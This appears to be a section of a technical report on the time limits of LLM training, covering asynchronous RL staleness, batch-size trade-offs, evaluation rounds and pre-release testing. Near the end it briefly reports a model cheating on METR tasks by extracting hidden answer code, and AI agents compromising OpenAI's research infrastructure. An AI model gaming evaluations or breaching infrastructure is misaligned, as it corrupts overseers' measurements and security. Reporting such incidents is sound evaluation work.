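Here w corrects for staleness. It is the token's probability under recent weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The ratio r is the token's probability under the weights being trained divided by its probability under the recent weights, so clipping keeps the model close only to its recent version. A is the rollout's advantage.

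The variant was tested on the 1.5-billion-weight model. Synchronous training scored 42.0 on AIME 2024, a difficult high-school math competition, and 89.2 on MATH 500, an easier set of problems.

| Staleness limit (training steps) | AIME 2024, ordinary PPO | AIME 2024, variant | MATH 500, ordinary PPO | MATH 500, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
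| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| None | 34.0 | 36.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

Ordinary PPO did worst at a staleness limit of 4 rather than at the loosest limits, which suggests that individual runs vary considerably. The variant lost at most a point on these tests at limits up to 8, but it couldn't fully compensate for unlimited staleness on the harder test.

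### Letting each rollout finish at its own pace

In *Laminar*, Sheng, Tong and colleagues (2025) object to how AReaL loads new weights. Rebuilding the caches after every interruption takes time, and a rollout that mixes several versions of the model may be worse to learn from. Laminar, a system from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, lets each rollout keep the weights it started with. A group of generating chips loads new weights only when it finishes its own batch, so the groups don't have to wait for one another. The latest weights are always available in the ordinary memory of each machine.

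Some groups would still be working on a handful of long rollouts with increasingly outdated weights. Laminar moves these rollouts onto a few groups and frees the others to start again with current weights. This works because generating the next token for 64 rollouts takes hardly longer than for eight. Moving the rollouts raised generation throughput by 26 percent without noticeably slowing the longest ones.

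With the batch fixed at 8,192 rollouts, on up to 1,024 chips, Laminar's training throughput was up to 5.48 times veRL's, and averaged 2.56 times veRL's on math tasks. But Sheng and colleagues found that a 7-billion-weight model improved only 1.77 times as fast with Laminar as with veRL, and a 32-billion-weight model only 1.59 times as fast. The speed of improvement matters more for planning a run, because processing more tokens is useful only if the model learns from them.

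In that test, veRL improved faster than the other asynchronous systems, including AReaL with its correction. This conflicts with Fu and colleagues' results, where AReaL reached similar scores in less time. Each team tuned its own system and may have known it better than its rival's, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence than either result.

### Separate hardware for agent training

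Tool use adds other delays. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) timed synchronous training on software tasks with 32 chips. A successful round averaged 366 seconds, of which generation took 54 percent, training 23 percent and setting up the environments 15 percent. When environments failed, the average rose to 513 seconds. Such failures occurred about once every ten rounds in Alibaba's production runs.

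RollArt sends each kind of work to hardware that suits it. Training runs on Nvidia H800s, which are strong in arithmetic. Tasks with many turns also run there, because the model has to process new text from the environment repeatedly. Tasks with few turns but long reasoning run on H20s, which have less arithmetic power but read memory faster. The environments run on ordinary processors. At equal cost, each type of chip could cut generation time roughly in half on the tasks that suited it.

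Scoring runs on a cloud service that supplies chips only when there are rollouts to score. In one test this freed four of the eight chips that had been generating and scoring, and generation time fell from 158 to 77 seconds. Each rollout also moves through generation, tool use and scoring independently, so a slow environment delays only the rollout using it.

With 128 chips and a 32-billion-weight model, RollArt completed rounds 2.05 times as fast as a synchronous baseline, 1.35 times as fast as a simple asynchronous system that trains on the previous round's rollouts, and 1.31 times as fast as AReaL's method. Gao and colleagues built all three baselines themselves and gave them several of RollArt's improvements, so the gains over ordinary systems could be larger.

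Some of the methods in the next table can be combined. RollPacker combined with a simple asynchronous system, for example, ran 1.71 times as fast as veRL in the same asynchronous mode.

| System | Measured gain | Baseline | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RollPacker | Rounds 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast | veRL | Fewer long answers in short rounds |
| Seer | Generation throughput 1.44 to 2.04 times as high | veRL | Shared cache and more complex scheduling |
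| APRIL | Generation throughput 1.09 to 1.50 times as high | Same software without APRIL | Rollouts that mix model versions |
| AReaL | Training 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast | veRL | Stale rollouts and rebuilt caches |
| Laminar | Throughput up to 5.48 times as high; learning 1.59 to 1.77 times as fast | veRL | Stale rollouts |
| RollArt | Rounds 1.31 to 2.05 times as fast | Three systems built by its developers | Several kinds of hardware; abandoned rollouts |

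### How much staleness is safe

*RollPacker* (Gao et al.) argues that asynchronous training often reduces accuracy, because long rollouts come from older weights than short ones. It says many researchers and developers hesitate to use asynchronous training for this reason. If so, accuracy would suffer mainly on problems that need long answers, which are often the hard ones.

The results from AReaL and Laminar suggest that the objection is overstated when developers limit staleness and choose a suitable training method. It is more justified when they do neither, as ordinary PPO's scores in AReaL's tests show. Agent training may also tolerate less staleness. In RollArt's test, training progressed faster at first with a limit of two versions than with a limit of one, but took slightly longer to reach the target score. ScaleRL, however, found that a limit of 8 worked best.

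These limits don't all use the same unit. Laminar's rollouts were at most four training steps old, but each step included 16 updates, so the lag could reach about 64 updates. Each update used only 512 rollouts. Laminar's limit of four steps therefore can't be applied directly to a system that makes one large update per step.

Developers have not settled on one approach. Reflection trained Beam asynchronously, on tokens generated by model versions that were five updates old on average. Alibaba used RollArt to train a model with hundreds of billions of weights for its coding product Qoder. That run used more than 3,000 chips and limited tokens to at most one version old. Meituan's LongCat team backed DORA, another asynchronous system. At Moonshot, Qin and colleagues still see a need for synchronous training because it is more stable and makes results easier to reproduce.

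### What asynchrony cannot remove

A limit on staleness also sets a minimum time for a run. Suppose the longest rollouts take time T, and a rollout must be no more than k updates old when the trainer uses it. The trainer can then make at most k updates while a longest rollout is in progress. If such rollouts are always in progress, N updates take at least

minimum time = N × T / k

With k = 1, this is N × T, the same wait for generation as in synchronous training. A limit of one update lets training overlap with generation but does not reduce the wait for the longest rollout. For 7,400 updates at 34 tokens per second, that wait came to between 40 and 2,500 days, depending on the length of the longest rollout. The next table shows the wait under looser limits.

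| Longest rollout (tokens) | Limit of 8 updates | Limit of 64 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 5 days | 15 hours |
| 100,000 | 31 days | 4 days |
| 1 million | 315 days | 39 days |

Faster generation would lower these figures, but adding chips would not. Speculative decoding at two tokens per pass could nearly halve them. A developer can also avoid the limit by abandoning rollouts that get too old, as RollArt does, but then the model never learns from the longest rollouts.

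AReaL's rule is looser than the formula because it limits how many rollouts the system has started, not how old each one can get. A very slow rollout can therefore exceed the formula's age limit while the trainer continues with others.

Replacing the weights in the middle of a rollout changes the calculation. PipelineRL, another asynchronous system, does this after each update, and AReaL does much the same. The end of a long rollout then comes from nearly current weights, although its beginning is as old as before. The minimum time stays the same if the limit applies to the oldest token, but halves if it applies to the average token, because at a steady generation speed the average token is half as old as the first. If developers set no limit on the early tokens, the formula no longer gives a minimum, and the question becomes how well a model can learn from text generated by many versions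 of itself. Fu and colleagues proved that such a rollout is equivalent to one from a single combined model, so importance weights still apply, but the proof doesn't make them less noisy.

Even then, the model can't learn from the outcome of a long task until the rollout ends, because a rollout is scored only at the end. A million-token rollout at 34 tokens per second takes 8.2 hours. With attempts of that length, a 90-day run has room for about 260 successive cycles of attempting the task, learning from the result and trying again, however many updates the trainer makes in between.

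### Balancing generation and training

An asynchronous system also loses time if one side regularly waits for the other. Trainers sit idle when finished rollouts arrive too slowly. In Alibaba's run on more than 3,000 chips, with five generating chips for each training chip, trainers spent up to 62 percent of a round waiting for rollouts. Gao and colleagues estimated that removing these waits would have cut training time by 22 percent. Changing the chip ratio and reusing more cached work made the first 25 steps 1.66 times as fast.

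Idle generators point to the opposite problem, where the trainer can't keep up and the staleness limit stops new rollouts from starting. If the limit is loose, the generators stay busy, but finished rollouts pile up and grow old before the trainer uses them. Fu and colleagues saw generation outpace training when they allowed only shorter responses, which reduced AReaL's advantage. The right balance can shift during a run as responses get longer or shorter.

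Staleness follows from a simple count. In a steadily running system,

average age of a rollout in updates = rollouts in progress or waiting / rollouts per update

When 4,000 rollouts are in progress or waiting and each update uses 500, the average rollout is eight updates old when the trainer uses it. If a developer doubles the number of chips and keeps twice as many rollouts in progress, the average age rises to 16 updates, unless each update also uses twice as many rollouts.

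## Reinforcement learning: more attempts per update or more updates

A developer who adds chips can keep rollouts from getting staler by using more of them in each update. Whether that pays depends on how much a model learns from a few large updates compared with many small ones. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, treat this as a question of dividing a fixed number of rollouts, C:

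C = problems per update × attempts per problem × updates

In reinforcement learning, different problems and multiple attempts at each problem can run in parallel, but updates have to run one after another. With 32 problems per update, a million rollouts are enough for about 3,900 updates with 8 attempts per problem, or 61 updates with 512 attempts per problem.

### How the best split changes with the budget

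Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 Nvidia H200 chip-hours to train three models with 4 to 8 billion weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B. In the main experiments, they sorted math problems by how often Qwen2.5-7B solved them in 16 attempts. The easy set had 6,000 problems that the model solved 30 to 60 percent of the time, and the hard set had 5,000 that it solved at most once.

They tried 32 to 1,024 problems per update and 8 to 2,048 attempts per problem, with at most 65,536 rollouts per update on the easy set and 16,384 on the hard set. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the number of rollouts per update. For each budget, they looked for the combination that scored highest on held-out problems.

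The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. The model improved quickly with 8 attempts but soon plateaued, while more attempts made it improve more slowly per rollout at first but for longer. On the easy set, 512 attempts worked best at the largest budgets, and 2,048 brought no further gain. On the hard set, the best number levelled off earlier, and 512 attempts gave a lower final score than smaller numbers.

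On the easy set, changing the number of problems per update moved the score by 1.9 percent, while changing the number of attempts moved it by 9.2 percent. On the hard set the two effects were closer, at 2.2 and 3.1 percent. When Cheng and colleagues cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of attempts stopped rising at 256, and 512 led to overfitting.

The researchers conclude that parallel and sequential compute are not interchangeable. On a small compute budget, hundreds of attempts per problem leave too few updates for the model to improve much. On a large budget, a run with 8 attempts per problem levels off even though it has 64 times as many updates as a run with 512 attempts per problem.

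### Why extra attempts help

Under GRPO, a problem contributes nothing to an update if all its attempts get the same score. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, 8 attempts will all fail 92 percent of the time. With 64 attempts the figure is 53 percent, and with 512 it is 0.6 percent.

On hard problems, extra attempts help the model find rare successes. Here, Cheng and colleagues found that large numbers of attempts most improved the share of held-out problems that the model solved at least once in four tries. On easy problems, where successes are already common, extra attempts mainly increased the share that the model solved in all four tries.

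Overall, fewer attempts still worked better on the hard set. Cheng and colleagues explain that making many attempts uses up much of the budget on problems the model never solves, which leaves room for fewer updates on the problems it can solve.

Theory gives a different answer for a model that trains on only one problem. After t updates with n attempts each, a simplified analysis bounds the remaining error by roughly

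a / (n × t) + b / t

where a is much larger than b. The first term comes from noise in the gradient, and doubling the attempts reduces it as much as doubling the updates. The second term shrinks only with more updates, so for a given number of rollouts, more updates with fewer attempts should be better.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the opposite result in their experiments to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem hurts performance on another. At equal compute, a model trained with 8 attempts solved some of the easy problems nearly always and others almost never, while a model trained with 128 attempts had more even results. This pattern is consistent with interference but doesn't prove that interference caused the result.

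They also tested whether extra attempts help by making the group's average score more precise. They generated 256 attempts per problem to calculate the advantages but trained on only 64 of them. The model did about as well as when they generated only 64 and worse than when it trained on all 256. The gain therefore came from training on more attempts, not from a more precise average.

### The ScaleRL curve

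Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how RL improves with compute. They developed the ScaleRL training method and found that scores followed an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

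In the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, a model with 8 billion weights trained on math problems for 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 updates. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half closely and put the ceiling at 64.5 percent on held-out problems. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, put the ceiling at 100 percent when fitted to the same data. If the run used 80 chips, the number they give for a single run, it took about 52 days, or 10 minutes per update.

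| Rollouts per update | GPU-hours to half of the gain (C_mid) | Steepness (B) | Ceiling (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 60.5% |
| 768 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |

Khatri and colleagues estimate an error margin of 2 percentage points for the ceiling, based on three repeated runs. The difference between 512 and 768 rollouts is well within that margin, but the gain at 2,048 exceeds it. Large batches took much longer to get halfway to their ceiling but ended higher.

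Allowing longer rollouts had nearly the same effect. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, with 768 rollouts per update, the ceiling rose to 64.5 percent and the halfway point moved to 11,272 GPU-hours. The larger batch is better for a developer short of time, because extra chips can't shorten the wait for longer rollouts.

Khatri and colleagues found that changing the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, with the total per update fixed, made little difference. This need not contradict Cheng and colleagues, who tried far more attempts and much larger batches. Khatri and colleagues expect that clearer differences might appear in batches of more than 2,000.

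They also compared two asynchronous setups, PipelineRL and one that generates a large batch of rollouts and makes up to eight updates from it. Both had similar performance ceilings, but PipelineRL reached its ceiling with less compute because chips spent less time idle. Staleness limits of four and eight updates worked equally well in PipelineRL.

### A critical batch size for reinforcement learning

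As in pretraining, larger batches eventually stop saving updates in proportion to their size. Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent looked for that point in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights on math problems, using 512 to 32,768 rollouts per update, on the same hardware each time. The next table shows four of their runs and the time each took to score about 77 percent on two years of AIME problems.

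| Rollouts per update | Updates | Total rollouts | Hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 | 78.8% |
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 | 77.5% |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 | 77.2% |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 | 78.0% |

Up to 8,192 rollouts per update, the model's score depended almost entirely on the total number of rollouts, however many updates they were divided into. Beyond that, the model needed about 60 percent more rollouts to reach the target score. That figure is approximate because Li, Wang and colleagues tested the model only at intervals, and some runs had already passed the target by the time they were tested. In a second experiment, with PPO and a different model, the limit was about 2,048 rollouts per update.

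The runs with 1,024 and 8,192 rollouts per update used the same total number of rollouts and reached nearly the same score, but the run with 8,192 took 29 percent less time, entirely because it used the same chips more efficiently during generation. Adding chips could save much more time. An update with 1,024 rollouts took about 6 minutes. With eight times as many chips, each chip would do the same amount of work in an update with 8,192 rollouts, so 15 of these larger updates could take about an hour and a half if communication added no time.

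The learning rate has to rise with the batch size. When Li, Wang and colleagues doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 rollouts without changing the learning rate, training needed 67 percent more rollouts and took 16.9 hours. When they also raised the learning rate by a factor of the square root of two, training took 9.5 hours.

Their runs made one update from each batch of rollouts, but many developers split a batch and make several updates from it. Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, studied that case with a 1.5-billion-weight math model, usually with eight updates per batch. They fit their results with

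rollouts needed = minimum rollouts × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

where the batch is all the rollouts generated in one round. Dividing both sides by the batch size gives the number of rounds:

rounds = minimum rollouts / batch size + minimum rollouts / critical batch size

This has the same form as the pretraining formula, with the second term as the floor. Increasing the batch from half the critical size to the critical size requires a third more rollouts but a third fewer rounds. The derivation holds only for fairly small batches, so the floor is a rough guide.

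When Li, Quan and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, the critical batch size fell from about 9,000 rollouts to 2,000. Longer steps overshoot more, and the square-root rule increases step length with batch size. Even with one update per batch, training with batches of 4,096 rollouts needed 20 to 45 percent more data than training with batches of 512 to reach the same accuracy, a larger penalty than Tencent's results would suggest. The models differ greatly in size and ability, so neither result settles what would happen in a frontier run.

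A developer can avoid part of the penalty by starting with small batches and enlarging them later. In one test, Li, Quan and colleagues used 512 rollouts per round for the first quarter of the data and 8,192 for the rest. The model came close to the accuracy reached with the best fixed batch size, and the run took 57 rounds instead of the 192 needed with 512 rollouts throughout.

Other kinds of RL point to similar limits, but at different batch sizes. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that scores rose steeply up to a batch size of 1,024 and levelled off at 2,048. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best batch size grew with training compute in two game environments.

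### Few large updates or many small ones in a long run

The ScaleRL curves allow an estimate of the trade-off for a much longer run. The longest run made 7,400 updates with 2,048 rollouts each, or about 15.2 million rollouts in total. Splitting the same rollouts into batches of 512 would give 29,600 updates.

| | 7,400 updates of 2,048 rollouts | 29,600 updates of 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 64% | 60% |
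| Time on 80 chips | 52 days | 52 days |
| Minimum time with unlimited chips | 5 days | 20 days |

The scores assume the model starts at 30 percent. Starting at 20 or 40 percent would change them by less than half a point. The minimum times use the earlier assumptions of 16,000-token rollouts, 34 tokens per second and a staleness limit of eight updates. Faster generation would shorten both minimums but leave the fourfold ratio between them unchanged.

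The time on 80 chips assumes that each rollout takes the same chip time in both runs. Small-batch rollouts may take less. Khatri and colleagues' runs with 768 rollouts per update typically made their first 1,000 updates in about 1,500 GPU-hours, which works out to roughly a third of the longest run's average GPU time per rollout. That would barely change the expected score, because the curve for 512 rollouts is almost flat after 30,000 GPU-hours. The curve is extrapolated at this length, since only the 2,048-rollout run went that far.

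At this budget, large updates give a better model and allow a shorter run. They overtake small ones between 27,000 and 40,000 GPU-hours, depending on the starting score. Below that point, a developer who uses large updates to finish sooner gets a lower score. After 16,000 GPU-hours, for example, the curves predict 59 percent for the small updates and 53 percent for the large ones.

### Giving some problems more attempts than others

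The methods discussed so far give every problem in a batch the same number of attempts. Adaptive methods try to get more learning from the same total by moving attempts to problems where they are more useful.

*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) found that a small Llama model needed at least eight attempts to solve more than 28 percent of the problems in MATH, a standard training set. The paper's method, AdaRoll-GRPO, selects the next problem to try after each attempt. In one example, four problems share 16 attempts. Two of them each produce one right and one wrong answer in two attempts, so the remaining 12 attempts go to the other two problems, five to one and seven to the other.

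Zong, Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training*, spread the budget over the whole run instead. Their method, CERO, estimates the value of more attempts at a problem from earlier results:

value = a × b / ((a + b) × (a + b + 1))

If the prior on a problem's success rate is uniform, a is the number of successes plus one and b is the number of failures plus one. The value is then 0.19 after two successes in eight attempts and 0.08 after none in eight. CERO also lowers a problem's priority as attempts on it accumulate. It then allocates attempts only to problems whose estimated value exceeds a threshold, which rises when the run is using its budget too quickly.

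AdaRoll-GRPO gives more attempts to a problem that the model keeps failing, to try to get a first success, while CERO moves those attempts to other problems. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also gives fewer attempts to problems that repeatedly produce no learning signal. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues report better results than ordinary GRPO with the same total number of rollouts, as do Zong and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues' results on the hard set support moving attempts to other problems, at least when a problem is far beyond the model's ability.

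Choosing attempts one by one also takes longer. If each choice has to wait for the previous attempt's score, 16 rollouts that could have run together must run one after another. For long tasks, that would cancel much of the benefit of having more chips. CERO avoids this by using results from earlier passes through the training data, so all the attempts in a batch can run in parallel.

### Larger models, longer tasks and elapsed time

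Frontier training runs are larger than these experiments. Khatri and colleagues came closest to frontier scale with a 50,000 GPU-hour run on Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion weights per token. It outperformed the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the RL compute. Beam is far larger than the 8-billion-weight model, and its RL run used about five times as many rollouts as the longest ScaleRL run. More problems are easy for better models, which should change the best number of attempts, but nobody has published a comparable sweep at that size.

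Most of the evidence also comes from math problems that a model answers in one turn. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) extends batch-size tests to agents that work in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. The tests train a model with 4 billion weights for 200 updates, with batches of 128 to 2,048. They compare GRPO with PPO, which uses a second model, called a critic, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. The critic reduces gradient noise, which makes small batches more useful, but its mistakes can push updates in the wrong direction, and a larger batch doesn't correct them.

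Long tasks also change what a developer should minimize. Cheng and colleagues count rollouts, and Khatri and colleagues count GPU-hours. Neither measure increases when a run needs an extra round of waiting, provided other work keeps the chips busy. This matters little if a rollout takes a few minutes, but a great deal if it takes hours. A developer who wants to finish such a run quickly should accept larger batches, and more rollouts in total, than one who wants to save compute. Li, Wang and colleagues measured the hours needed to reach a score, but they kept the number of chips fixed, so their best batch size of 8,192 may not be best for a cluster that can grow with the batch.

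## Evaluating a model and deciding what to run next

Developers compare batch sizes, optimizers and data by testing the resulting checkpoints. Testing lengthens development only when other work has to wait for the results.

Routine checks usually don't delay training, because a developer can copy a checkpoint to separate chips and test it there while training continues. This works as long as people are willing to act on the results a little late.

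Other tests determine which experiment to run next. A team comparing two data mixtures can't start the run that will use the better one until the test is finished, so the test is on the critical path, along with the experiments before and after it.

Safety and capability tests before release delay the release itself. They needn't delay the developer's next model, which can start training in the meantime.

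### The minimum time for a round of tests

As with rollouts in synchronous RL, all the attempts at a benchmark's tasks can run at once, but the round can't end before the slowest one does. Someone then has to work out what the results mean:

shortest round = longest attempt + scoring + human judgment

When each round depends on the one before, these times add up.

One machine would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to run a benchmark of 500 tasks that take the model two hours on average and eight hours at most. With 100 machines, the benchmark would take at most 18 hours under the scheduling bound that Lu and colleagues proved for rollouts, which adds the average work per machine (10 hours) to the longest task (8 hours). With 500 machines, it would take eight hours, and adding more machines would not shorten it.

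Suppose a team needs four such rounds, each testing a change that depends on the previous result. The attempts alone take 32 hours. If scoring takes one hour per round and a decision takes two, the total is 44 hours, plus any time needed to train the changed models. This assumes people are at work whenever a round ends. If the team starts each round at 6 p.m., reads the results the next morning and starts another round that evening, the four rounds take nearly four days.

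Some published tests have much longer tasks than this, and others have shorter ones. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 75 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so a faster model also shortens its own evaluation. MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, takes much longer. When OpenAI used it to test o1, a 2024 model, it gave the agent 24 hours for each competition and up to 100 hours in some experiments. Four rounds of 100 hours, each depending on the one before, would take almost 17 days.

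Running tasks in parallel often takes some engineering. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by spreading agent tests over hundreds of rented virtual machines. Once a developer has such a system, most of the remaining wait is for the longest task to finish and for people to read the results.

### Cost and scoring

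Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, an average of less than $2 per attempt. Costs vary widely around that average. Using data from the same leaderboard, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $163 for one run of a 50-task software benchmark and a maximum of $1,600. The most expensive run of GAIA, which tests general assistance, cost $2,829. Cost also depends on the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and memory. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a study in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations.

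These sums are a serious obstacle for a university group but small for a frontier developer, which can usually afford to run all the tasks at once. It may still want a cheaper test for frequent use. Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails are little help in ranking them. This removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking of agents. It predicted their actual scores much less reliably, especially for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds. The shorter test is therefore better suited to choosing between two training methods than to deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. It also saves money more reliably than time, because a round gets shorter only if the longest tasks are among those removed.

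Scoring an evaluation can be harder than running it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. More chips would have let METR run more attempts, but wouldn't have settled how to count the ones that involved cheating.

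After paying for a set of runs, Kapoor and colleagues searched the logs with a language model and discovered that one scaffold had leaked test data to the agent. They had to discard that scaffold's results. A developer that makes the same discovery partway through a series of dependent experiments may have to repeat every experiment that relied on the faulty scores.

### Testing before release

Developers report their tests in a system card, a document published with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers health advice, hallucinations, resistance to misuse, alignment and dangerous capabilities, among other subjects. Different teams can run most of these tests at the same time. Outside organizations, including government institutes, do some of the testing and often get access only shortly before release.

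miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected testing periods from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research and a person checked only some of it, so the dates need some caution. The last entry in the next table comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Testing period |
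|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days, including a wait for updated versions |

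The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most kinds of serious risk. Every testing period in the table is shorter. These periods show how much time developers allowed, which can be less than a thorough test needs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did not formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

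SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are an example of dependent rounds. The group, which studies biological risks, got access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With a separate layer of safety filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, one of which refused every such request in the same setup. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model four days later. The second round of tests couldn't begin until OpenAI had made the change that the first round prompted. The wait between the preliminary findings and the updated versions took seven of the 22 days from first access to release.

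### How much compute goes into final runs

Developers also use evaluations to guide the much larger body of experiments behind a released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for Epoch AI how much of three companies' R&D compute went into the final training of released models.

| Company | Period of spending | Compute spending | Share for final runs |
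|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu matched the spending to models released about three months later and converted each model's training compute into money:

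cost = FLOP / (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assumed utilization of about 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour for an H800. At 25 percent and $2, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2.2 million. The favourable ends of both ranges give $1.2 million, and the unfavourable ends give $5.6 million. To combine such uncertainties, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. Within each draw, all models shared the same utilization and price, since a market-wide error would affect them all.

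These estimates are rough. The article gives two ranges for utilization in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix, and the lower range would make RL considerably more expensive. Hailuo 02, a video model, makes up about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's spending falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5. This is a lower bound because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed total covers only fees to outside providers, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 percent. None of these uncertainties seems large enough to make final runs the majority of spending at any of the three companies.

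A share of spending can't be used as a share of time in Amdahl's formula. It costs the same to run a thousand one-week experiments on 100 chips each as to run ten on 10,000 chips each. With 100,000 chips, the thousand small experiments can all finish in a week. If each of the ten large ones depends on the result of the one before, they take ten weeks no matter how many chips are available.

### Why some experiments have to wait

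The remaining compute went into trials at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models the companies never released. Much of this work can run in parallel. But researchers choose many experiments based on earlier results, and they usually run a large trial after small ones suggest it is worthwhile. Even a clear success leads to further tests, because an improvement may stop working when combined with other changes to the model.

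With extra chips, a team can sometimes run experiments at the same time instead of one after another. Suppose it has four possible changes and wants to know which to adopt. Testing them one after another, each on top of the best version so far, takes five runs in four rounds. If the changes don't affect one another, the team can test the original and each single change together in one round. If they do, it has to run all 16 combinations to be sure of finding the best one, and with ten changes it would have to run 1,024. The team also can't test a change before thinking of it, so when a strange result suggests a new idea, the test of that idea has to come in a later round.

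A developer that tracks only chip utilization would miss a delay in one chain of work if other work kept the chips busy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an example. In July, the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August, it restricted the Astra models to more secure systems. Over the following week, the chips allocated to RL on those models fell by 59 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. Total use hardly changed, although the work on Astra had slowed.

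### Ways to wait less

Small-scale trials are the most common way to get an answer sooner. Training a model with a tenth of the weights on a tenth of the text takes a hundredth of the compute, but the minimum training time shrinks much less. If the critical batch size follows the formula from Zhang and colleagues, the small run still needs about 30 percent as many consecutive updates as the large one when each uses its critical batch size. The small run saves more time if its model also has fewer layers, and it saves the most if the developer was short of chips.

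A small trial can mislead when the better choice changes with scale, as the best batch size did in the ScaleRL experiments. Small models can also fail every task in a difficult benchmark. Researchers then have to compare prediction error or results on easier tasks, and hope that an improvement on those measures carries over to the difficult benchmark.

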